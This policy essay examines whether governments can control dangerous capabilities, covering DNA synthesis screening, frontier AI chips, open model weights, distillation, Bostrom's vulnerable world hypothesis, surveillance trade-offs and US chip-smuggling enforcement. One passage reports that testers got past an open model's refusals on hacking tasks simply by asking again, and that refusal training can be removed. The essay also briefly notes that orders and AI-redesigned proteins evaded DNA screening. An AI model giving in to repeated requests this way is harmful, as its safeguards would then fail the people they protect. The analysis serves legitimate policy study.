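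That leaves a fifth of the market with firms that haven't promised to screen orders. Screening costs money, so a firm that skips it can charge less. Buyers can also disguise an order. In a test reported in 2024, the MIT researchers Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt split up and camouflaged pieces of the 1918 influenza virus and ordered them from 38 companies, 36 of which shipped them.

AI has created another gap in screening. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers used protein-design models to rewrite the sequences of 72 dangerous proteins so that they looked unfamiliar but might still work. Commercial screening programs missed many of the new versions. After developers updated the programs, they caught about 97 percent of the versions most likely to function. The team worked only on computers and did not make the proteins. Benchtop synthesisers, which print short strands of DNA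 in the buyer's own laboratory, are a further problem because no outside company sees the order unless the manufacturer builds screening into the machine.

American law restricts who may possess smallpox and other listed pathogens, but at the start of 2026 no federal law required every DNA company to screen its orders. In 2024 the White House had told agencies that scientists with federal research grants should buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that policy within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. In January 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to make screening compulsory. The European Commission had proposed a similar requirement in December 2025, and Britain had published voluntary guidance in 2024.

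A compulsory rule would extend screening to the remaining companies but would not by itself catch a well-disguised order. To catch one, companies would have to compare what the same customer has bought from each of them. The difficulty of the laboratory work adds to the protection that screening provides. The Canadian team had long experience with poxviruses, and a novice with the same parcels would probably have produced nothing. If AI models become good at guiding novices through that work, both protections will weaken.

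### Chips, weights and distillation

Developers train a frontier model by adjusting its weights, often more than a trillion numbers, over months of computation on specialised chips. By 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI had about 200,000 of these chips at a single site in Memphis. The supply chain for the chips relies on unusually few companies. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's. The fast memory beside each processor comes from three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Chip makers print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines for this.

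The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and has persuaded the Dutch government to block exports of ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines there. China is developing replacements. Huawei already sells its own AI chips, and Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese laboratory had built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet machine, though it had not yet made a working chip. Smuggling and foreign data centres that rent out chips also weaken the restrictions.

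Leicht argues in *Locked Down* that states lost the fight over encryption because the technology was too elusive to control, whereas AI depends on centralised infrastructure that a government can reach. This is true of training but much less true of a finished model, which is only a file. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive.

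A thief or an employee could copy such a file. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them for anyone to download. Developers now guard their best models more closely, but many companies publish weights on purpose. Publication lets outsiders run a model privately, adapt it and study it, but the developer cannot recall the copies. Users can often also remove a model's training to refuse harmful requests, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a report by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a hacking task in AISI's tests, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

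Export controls can still help after a model's weights are published, but Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that they have to apply at the right chokepoints. One possible chokepoint is the hardware that runs the models. The largest open-weight models need a rack of expensive chips, so a person with a laptop cannot run them at full size. That barrier is low for anyone who can rent a server, and it falls over time. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, includes a 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less.

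Competitors can also gain some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In *distillation*, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains a weaker model on the answers. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that it had trained several smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its own open model, R1. One of the smaller models, with 32 billion weights, solved 73 percent of the problems from a hard mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead gave a model of the same size the kind of trial-and-error training that had produced R1, it solved 47 percent, and the training cost more.

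In 2023 Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley found that models distilled from ChatGPT's answers picked up its confident style but gained little factual accuracy. Distillation works best on skills that the answers show step by step, so developers have begun hiding their models' reasoning. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that many observers credit distillation for much of China's recent progress, although several leading Chinese laboratories deny it. For a government, distillation means that even structured access leaks some of a model's abilities, because every paying customer receives its answers.

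### How far behind are open-weight models?

How long a capability takes to get from closed models to open-weight ones is a rough measure of how long control of the frontier lasts. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag on 3 December 2026 using an index that combines many tests. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. A closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

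The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. Raschka's count also starts when a closed model goes on sale, though its developer may have had that model, or a stronger one, for months before.

Other measurements give longer lags. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months, slightly more than in October 2025. AISI found that the best open-weight models of spring and early summer 2026 performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier on hacking skills. For most of 2025, that gap was six to ten months. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that US government evaluators put DeepSeek V4-Pro about eight months behind and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, about six.

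Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analyzed 17 benchmarks, found that open models trail closed ones by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, so the longer figure is probably closer to the real difference in ability. Nearly all the estimates fall between three and ten months.

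The lag may not shrink. Tom's Hardware reports that tighter American rules on renting chips and better defences against distillation could stretch it to nine months for Chinese models. Chinese policy could also lengthen it. According to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, draft Chinese rules would restrict exports of some of the most capable models, including those in the world's top ten.

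### What happens as training gets cheaper

Even if nobody published, stole or distilled a frontier model, more people would eventually be able to train its equal. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why with a simple model. A developer spends *i* dollars on computing. Hardware prices determine how many operations, *b*, that money buys, and the quality of the training methods determines what performance, *p*, those operations produce:

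b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i))

Computing power gets cheaper over time, and researchers find methods that need fewer operations. The cost of reaching a given level of performance therefore falls, and more people can afford it (the *access effect*). A fixed budget also buys better performance, so the biggest spenders move further ahead (the *performance effect*). As a result, a new capability appears first in the largest developers' models, then in those of mid-sized companies, and finally in those of small groups and individuals.

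Pilz and colleagues cite research on image recognition in which the computation needed for a fixed accuracy halved every nine months, a 2.5-fold improvement a year. The price of a given amount of AI computing halved about every two years, or 1.4-fold a year. Together, these trends cut the cost of reaching a fixed accuracy about 3.6-fold a year. For language models, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the computation needed halved about every eight months, which implies a fourfold fall in cost a year with the same hardware trend. All these figures describe trends up to 2023 or earlier.

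The price of running a model can fall much faster than the cost of training one. More recently, AISI compared pairs of models on hacking tasks that both models solved every time. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28, about 45 times less. GLM-5.2 was only about 2.5 times cheaper than Opus 4.6, the closed model it matched, which was released four months earlier. These are advertised prices, so they depend on what each company chooses to charge as well as the cost of running the model. Tasks that both models always solve are also likely to be the easier ones.

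Suppose, cautiously, that the cost of training a model with a fixed capability falls threefold a year. If it costs $1 billion today, the cost after *t* years is:

C(t) = $1,000,000,000 / 3ᵗ

If a project costs $1 billion and its cost falls by a factor of three each year, it will cost $333 million after one year, $111 million after two, $37 million after three and about $4 million after five. Only a handful of companies could afford the project at first, but after five years a small firm, a rich individual or a well-funded terrorist group could. This result depends heavily on the assumed rate of decline.

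| Budget of the group that wants the model | Wait if costs halve each year | Wait if they fall threefold | Wait if they fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 3.3 years | 2.1 years | 1 year |
| $10 million | 6.6 years | 4.2 years | 2 years |
| $1 million | 10 years | 6.3 years | 3 years |
| $10,000 | 16.6 years | 10.5 years | 5 years |

### How much time a chokepoint buys

A government that restricts chips makes computing more expensive for the people it wants to stop. If costs fall threefold a year, a restriction that triples the price delays those people by one year, and one that raises it tenfold delays them by about two. Restrictions that also stopped hardware from getting cheaper would delay them longer, but better training methods would still spread. On the image-recognition figures, the cost of a capability would then fall from $1 billion to $10 million in five years instead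 of 3.6.

These delays apply only to people who have to train the model themselves. Others need only wait until they can get a copy, which currently takes months because some developers publish their weights. To extend the wait to the several years shown in the table, governments would need every developer rich enough to reach the frontier to keep its weights private and secure. The United States cannot achieve this through its own laws because the best open-weight model comes from a Chinese company, though it can slow Chinese developers by withholding chips.

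Leicht thinks a determined state could stay ahead for longer by using the most advanced AI to watch for imitators, widen its lead and monitor chips wherever they are. This is possible in principle, but it assumes that one state, or a few acting together, can control the production of advanced chips everywhere. Monitoring chips would also miss dangerous models that need little computing power. AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure model, took roughly a thousandth of the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-3 at around the same time, and Pilz and colleagues warn that similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon.

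The performance effect offers some reassurance, because defenders with the newest models can look for weaknesses before attackers with older models find them. This works best if better AI keeps producing better defences. Pilz and colleagues doubt that it always will, since even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model designed. Some dangers also have a threshold. Once a model is good enough to help a novice make an epidemic virus, it remains that dangerous however much the leading models improve.

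How useful a few months' lead is therefore depends on what defenders must do in that time. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. A software company can respond by shipping its fixes faster, and a lead of three to ten months gives it ample time to prepare. In 2020, even with governments spending billions of dollars, it took about eleven months to get from the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus to the first authorisation of a thoroughly tested Western vaccine, and longer to vaccinate most people.

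## How reliable would policing have to be?

Controls on supplies delay the spread of a dangerous capability, but they stop working once it is cheap and its ingredients are widely available. A government then has to find people who intend harm and stop them before they act, which is called *preventive policing*. A country can survive even if ordinary policing often fails to prevent murders. But if individuals could each kill millions, it could survive very few failures, and a simple model gives a rough estimate of how few.

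### Easy nukes

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's main example starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom supposes that anyone could then have made a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery, without fissile material. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. If the American government had closed its physics departments, some of the dismissed physicists would have guessed the reason, and scientists abroad would have made the same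 discovery. After the first cities burned, governments might have banned glass, seized batteries, raided homes and executed anyone who kept the materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build another bomb.

The *vulnerable world hypothesis* holds that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless the world sufficiently leaves its *semi-anarchic default condition*. That condition has three parts:

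- States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to break the law, even in ways that more than 99 percent of people strongly oppose.
- The world has limited capacity for global governance. It has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly where states' vital security interests are involved.
- People and states have diverse motives. Many pursue money, power or comfort, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the *apocalyptic residual*, would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

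Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Fifteen percent is now about 1.2 billion people. The two world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic together killed less than half that share of humanity.

He distinguishes four ways in which a technology could cause such devastation.

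| Type | Bostrom's example | What goes wrong | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nukes | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction | Extremely effective policing in every country |
| 2a | Safe first strike | Powerful states gain by using a devastating weapon, for instance because whoever attacks first survives | Global governance |
| 2b | Worse global warming | A great many people each gain from a slightly harmful act | Rules that every state enforces |
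| 0 | Surprising strangelets | A technology that seems worth using has a hidden flaw, such as a physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution before use |

Policing individuals matters most for Type 1. Such a weapon does not have to be easy to make if it is destructive enough. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. But if the same effort produced a virus that could kill billions, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

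### Why narrower measures fall short

As the easy nukes example shows, secrecy fails if other people can rediscover the idea, and controls on materials fail if the ingredients are already in every home. Deterrence works only on people who fear punishment, and Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million does not, which would be over 8,000 people today. If each of them could destroy a city and police stopped 99 percent of them, the rest would still destroy about 80 cities.

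Bostrom estimates that even if persuasion halved the apocalyptic residual, the risk would fall by only 5 or 10 percent, because a new weapon might need anywhere from one to thousands of willing users to devastate civilisation. He favours slowing dangerous research, such as laser enrichment of uranium, and speeding up protective research. But if nobody ever finds an adequate defence, this only delays the danger.

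That leaves preventive policing and global governance, and some dangers call for both. An engineered virus released in one country would spread to the others, so a state that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everybody, even if it refused because its constitution protected their privacy.

Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. He sets aside most of the downsides of surveillance and world government, saying they are already well known. He reaches no overall verdict, but concludes that the more probable the hypothesis is, the stronger the reason to build up both capacities.

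### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what intensive surveillance might look like, and deliberately uses Orwellian names. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted video and sound to the cloud. Software classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and which objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches the feed and can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a drone or a police unit. The software blurs intimate body parts, and both people and machines monitor the officers for abuse.

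Bostrom calculates that if the price fell to about $140 per person a year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1 percent of world output, or roughly $1.2 trillion a year for today's population. The $140 is an assumption about future prices. He thinks the system might save money overall by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes.

He also doubts that governments could wait for a clear threat before building a surveillance system. Someone might publish a dangerous recipe with only hours or days of warning, while a reliable one would take years to set up. A government could build the system early and leave it mostly unused, but he accepts that this would make oppression more likely.

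A smaller version would put tags only on people on a watch list. This could work as long as an attack still required rare skills, because the police would know roughly whom to watch.

### How many attacks would the police have to stop?

Bostrom asks for "extremely high reliability" but gives no figure. John Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, offers a model from which one can work it out. Sotos, a physician with the California National Guard, wanted to explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations. He supposes that *E* people or groups are each able to end civilisation, and that each has the same probability *P* of doing so in any year. The probability that civilisation survives for *y* years is then:

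C(y) = (1 − P)^(E × y)

Setting this probability to one half gives the median survival time, which for small *P* is approximately:

median ≈ 0.7 / (E × P) years

To estimate *E*, Sotos searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for publications on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. He found about 1.56 million author names, of which roughly 180,000 appeared on five or more publications. The count is an estimate of how many people could use a civilisation-ending technique if somebody discovered one. No known technique would let them end civilisation, and Sotos says that far fewer of them engineer organisms.

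Suppose each of the 180,000 has a one in ten million chance per year of attempting an attack. Then *E × P* is 0.018, which means one attempt every 56 years on average, and median survival is 0.7/0.018, or about 39 years. But the risk of destruction reaches 1 percent after about seven months and 5 percent after less than three years.

Sotos did not include the police, but they need only one more term. If they intercept a share *q* of all attempts, *P* becomes *P*(1 − *q*), and:

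median ≈ 0.7 / (E × P × (1 − q)) years

| Share of attempts intercepted | Median survival with 180,000 capable people | Median survival with 1.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39 years | 4 years |
| 50 percent | 78 years | 8 years |
| 90 percent | 390 years | 39 years |
| 96 percent | 970 years | 97 years |
| 99 percent | 3,900 years | 390 years |
| 99.6 percent | 9,700 years | 970 years |

For civilisation to have an even chance of lasting about 1,000 years, the police must therefore stop 96 percent of attempts if 180,000 people have the ability, or 99.6 percent if 1.8 million do. For a 95 percent chance, they would have to stop about 99.7 percent with 180,000 capable people and 99.97 percent with 1.8 million.

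### How far to trust these numbers

No one has measured *P*, and the estimated survival time depends heavily on it. Without police, civilisation's median survival would be 3,900 years if *P* were one in a billion, but less than four years if it were one in a million. An average can also understate the risk from the most dangerous person, who studies genetics in order to carry out an attack. Sotos points out that a single capable person who is certain to act reduces the survival time to zero.

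Neither *E* nor *P* is likely to stay constant. If the number of capable people rose by 2 percent a year, a median of 1,000 years would shrink to about 150, by Sotos's formula for growth. The police would have to keep improving to hold the risk steady.

Sotos also assumes that attackers act independently. But news of a failed attempt might inspire others, and plotters who work together have more skills but give the police more chances to find an informer. Police failures might not be independent either. If attackers learned of a method that the sensors could not detect, or bribed the right official, an interception rate of 96 percent could fall close to zero. If real attempts came only once in 56 years, the police could not check their rate against experience and would have to rely on drills.

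A surveillance system also accuses innocent people. If the police watched only the 180,000 researchers and wrongly flagged one in a thousand each year, they would raise 180 false alarms annually, or about 10,000 for every genuine attempt. Bostrom thinks that after the destruction of a few great cities, people would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for each real plotter. Without such a disaster, a government would struggle to keep public support for a system that had never visibly caught anyone.

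Sotos assumes in his model that no defence exists, though he notes that a good one would reduce *E*. He doubts that defences would keep up with attacks, because each attack may need its own remedy, perhaps in billions of doses, before the disease becomes established.

His most pessimistic assumption is that every attempt succeeds. If only 4 percent would succeed, median survival would be about 970 years even if the police stopped none of them, the same as if every attempt would work but the police stopped 96 percent. A determined group's chance of failing on its own therefore matters as much as its chance of being caught.

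### What Aum Shinrikyo could and could not do

The best evidence on this comes from Aum Shinrikyo, the wealthy Japanese cult that sprayed harmless anthrax over Tokyo. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, describes its biological weapons programme as the most extensive found outside a state. The cult had its first toxin laboratory by 1990 and later built two more. In 1993 its leader took 16 doctors and nurses to Zaire on a supposed medical mission, hoping to bring back the Ebola virus, according to Olson's *Aum Shinrikyo* (1999). Members tried to spread botulinum toxin around government buildings in Tokyo, and tried again at the time of the crown prince's wedding.

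*The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* counts ten attempts by the Aum Shinrikyo cult to use anthrax and botulinum toxin, all of which failed. The cult did much more harm with chemical weapons. Its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed thirteen people and injured more than 5,500, as Zanders recounts in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

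*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) used interviews with insiders to study why the cult had such difficulty. Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, said that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, whereas growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Sotos's definition of *E* already excludes people without such skills, but the cult's failures suggest that counting everyone with the money, training and intent would give a number much too high.

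Aum's failures do not show that the chance of success is negligible. A method that worked one time in five would still fail ten times in a row about once in nine. Aum's attempts were also not independent tests, since the same people kept making similar mistakes. Bleek concludes that failure did not discourage them. But even a successful attack would have fallen far short of ending civilisation, because neither anthrax nor botulinum toxin spreads readily from person to person.

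Aum is also a case of police missing a visible warning. *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* reports that residents complained of foul smells from the cult's headquarters on 29 June 1993. By the next day officials had registered 41 complaints and asked to inspect the building, but the cult refused. The officials took air samples outside and found no obvious danger to health. On 1 July, as mist rose from the roof, residents made another 118 complaints. The authorities already suspected the cult of abducting people, but lacked strong evidence and left it alone. Cameras worn by everyone would have revealed the plot, but a legal power to enter the building might have revealed it too.

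The one successful attack with a highly dangerous pathogen between 1975 and 2016 came from an insider. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* recounts that American investigators concluded a government bioweapons researcher had stolen anthrax from his own laboratory and posted it to politicians and journalists in 2001. Five people died. The researcher had the skills and materials that Aum lacked, which is a reason to vet people who work with dangerous pathogens closely rather than watch everyone equally.

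### Is the world really vulnerable?

The economist Robin Hanson wrote in a 2018 blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, that nobody had shown him data indicating that small groups were becoming able to do more damage. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed that one person acting alone cannot kill more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that nuclear weapons and AK-47s were about equally lethal per dollar, and that the heavier weapons need large support teams.

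The best answer to Hanson's objection is that we can learn little about a new kind of weapon from trends in existing ones. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) recalls in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, predicted as an explosives expert that the atomic bomb would never go off. Hanson's objection is stronger against the claim that the danger is already growing.

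Hanson also warns against basing law on extreme cases, because for every unlikely disaster that more government would prevent, someone can imagine another that it would cause. He objects that Bostrom looks for overlooked benefits of governance but not for overlooked costs. Bostrom can reply that he offers only one consideration among many. That is a reasonable limit for a philosophy paper, but a legislature would have to weigh the costs before acting on his argument.

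Nielsen takes the hypothesis seriously but doubts that anyone can test it in the usual way, because it covers all possible future technologies. He contrasts it with a *Friendly World Hypothesis*, which holds that such ruinous capabilities are extremely unlikely to appear even if the world stays semi-anarchic. That hypothesis is also untestable, although many technologists take it for granted. To show that an untestable danger may still be plausible, Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sand, whose inhabitants have never seen fire. They would have no reason to suspect that a strong spark and a little oxygen could set the whole surface on fire.

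He is reluctant to accept the Panopticon, and asks whether people could design "provably beneficial surveillance" that suppresses catastrophic risks while protecting liberties at least as well as they are protected today. By "provably" he means very strong safeguards rather than a mathematical proof. He is encouraged that Apple seems to have done little harm, even though it knows more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about most citizens. But Apple has no power to arrest people, so its record is weak evidence about how a police force would behave.

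### Could surveillance make things worse?

Cheap vaccines and better masks could defeat an engineered virus, and quicker research would bring them sooner. For this reason, some advocates of faster technological progress think new inventions will protect people better than surveillance. But an attacker may need to succeed only once, while a defence has to reach people almost everywhere, so inventing a weapon and its defence at the same time would not make anyone safe.

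These critics also object that a government able to prevent disasters may choose not to. Many states, for example, subsidise fossil fuels although they could tax them. A world surveillance state might also develop dangerous weapons to protect itself, and suppress inventions that threatened its rule. The best reply is that even a selfish ruler has reason to prevent a plague, which could kill the ruler too. But that ruler would still have an incentive to build weapons, and Bostrom concedes in a note that his remedies could increase the total danger.

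*Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, by the Belgrade astronomer Milan Ćirković, proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the people who would destroy civilisation. The effect is named after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Harsh surveillance could then create more attackers, and governments would respond with still harsher surveillance. Ćirković would rather work against totalitarian movements and map possible technologies in advance, so that researchers can avoid the black balls. Such a map could also show attackers where to look.

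His evidence for the effect comes mainly from the novel and scholarship on totalitarian ideology, and Aum developed in a democracy. Still, the model can easily include it. If surveillance multiplies the number of attempts by *r*, it reduces the danger only when *r*(1 − *q*) is less than one. A system that intercepted 96 percent of attempts would do more harm than good on this measure only if it made them more than 25 times as common. If it intercepted only half, doubling the number of attempts would cancel the benefit. Ćirković's warning therefore applies most to surveillance that is harsh but ineffective.

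## Do governments have the capacity to enforce control and limit harm?

No government polices its people as closely as Bostrom's Panopticon would, but several already try to keep advanced technology away from particular users. American export controls on AI chips are a good test of how well a government can do this, because chips are a chokepoint for training frontier models and are physical objects that someone has to ship. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that one of the company's newest systems weighs nearly 1.8 tonnes.

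### From a licence rule to a crate of servers

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the export controls on chips. An exporter first works out whether a chip is powerful enough to fall under the rules, then checks the destination and the buyer. If the sale needs a licence, the exporter applies to BIS, which consults other departments and may attach conditions. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, for example, a company may apply to sell certain advanced chips to China, but it may ship no more than half as many there as it sells for use in the United States. The Chinese buyer must also screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The exporter then files the shipment details electronically, and customs officers can stop the chips at the port.

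BIS relies on end-use checks to monitor exports abroad, in which an official visits a buyer before the sale or looks for the goods afterwards. Its officers made just over 1,400 of these checks in fiscal year 2024, according to a bill reproduced on congress.wiki, and the bureau processed more than 45,000 licence applications in calendar 2024. The Commerce Department's inspector general found that officers carry out post-shipment checks on less than 1 percent of items exported to China and Hong Kong (Commerce OIG, 2026).

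Until November 2026, a company in Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand could usually buy advanced chips without a licence. A smuggler therefore needed only a buyer there who would send the chips on to China, and BIS had no licence application to examine. On 19 November, BIS began requiring licences for those three countries, as well as Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

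The new rule gives more work to a small staff. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026), the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told Congress that its enforcement unit had $122 million and 299 positions for fiscal 2026, with 25 officials stationed overseas. He asked for $301 million, 669 positions and 65 officials overseas, and said the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". Each agent handles 26 cases on average and has another 19 leads waiting, according to the bureau's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025). The Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge* reports that one officer covered all of South-East Asia and Australia.

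### How many chips reach China illegally?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. That would be about a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. The first method starts with the chips reported in indictments and news investigations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations, failed deliveries and undetected smuggling. The last adjustment matters most. If a quarter of smuggling is detected, 100,000 known chips imply 400,000 in total, but if 80 percent is detected, they imply only 125,000. Epoch AI's central guess is a quarter, partly by analogy with tax evasion. The second method estimates sales inside China, where selling the chips is legal, by multiplying the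 number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells a year (roughly 200 to 12,000), and then adds chips that bypass dealers. The first method gave a median of 530,000 and the second 700,000.

Other estimates are similar. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The newsletter ChinaTalk later estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent estimates would be. Customs records provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of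 exports to China.

### The prosecutions of 2025 and 2026

The early cases were fairly small. In November 2025 prosecutors in Florida charged four people with sending Nvidia chips to China (Department of Justice, *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*). Their front company was presented as an estate agent, and about 400 chips reached China. The next month prosecutors in Texas announced that the company Hao Global and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving $160 million of chips.

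A much larger case followed in March 2026, when prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two others. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in South-East Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers on the group's instructions, and a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes for China. The sum is about twenty times the enforcement unit's annual budget. The group allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers to deceive auditors. Before a Commerce Department inspection, security cameras filmed two of the men using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the dummies. One of the two, the contractor Willy Sun, pleaded guilty in October, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*.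 The charges against the co-founder and the third man remain allegations.

Also in October, police arrested Greg Lui, a Californian dealer whom prosecutors accuse of smuggling more than $300 million of hardware. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes an order for 27 servers whose paperwork listed Kuala Lumpur as the destination. An alleged accomplice soon told a Malaysian official by email that all 27 had gone on to China.

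These cases show that investigators can reconstruct a large scheme, but usually after the chips have gone. They also show how much the system depends on sellers, who have little incentive to look hard for reasons to refuse a profitable sale. American officials think Nvidia should have noticed that the Thai buyer in the Super Micro case lacked the data-centre space for so many servers, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*. Nvidia replied that a start-up's growth plans in a friendly country are no reason for suspicion.

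### Tracking chips by location

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require chipmakers to track where their advanced chips are. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three possible methods: inspections, written assurances from companies, and signals from the chips. Written assurances would not have stopped the Super Micro scheme, whose members allegedly forged their paperwork.

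Signals would be harder to fake. A trusted computer sends the chip a message and times the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key. Since a signal travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, the greatest possible distance is:

distance ≤ 200 km × (round-trip time in milliseconds) / 2

If a computer in Kuala Lumpur gets an answer from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Mainland China is about twice as far. A slow network can make a chip appear farther away than it is, but a smuggler cannot make it appear closer, and a dummy server could not answer at all.

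The method fails if someone extracts the secret key. A smuggled chip can also stay offline, in which case inspectors would know that it was missing but not where it was. They could still visit the owners of chips that don't respond instead of choosing warehouses almost at random, which would help an agency with 25 officials abroad. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said that Nvidia staff had privately told him they could meet the requirements.

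On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its tracking software, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that, days later, congressional leaders agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two related bills to the annual defence bill. Congress has not yet passed the defence bill.

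### What can the government AI institutes find out?

Working out what an AI model can do takes researchers as skilled as those who built it, whereas a chip inspector only has to check whether a server is in the right building. Britain created the AI Security Institute (AISI) to test models in 2023. The United States set up a counterpart the same year and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025.

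| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Britain's science and technology ministry | National Institute of Standards and Technology |
| Budget | About £66 million for 2025–26 | Up to $10 million for fiscal 2026 |
| Staff | More than 100 technical specialists | Probably a few dozen, judging by the budget |
| Legal power to demand a model | None | None |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements with developers |

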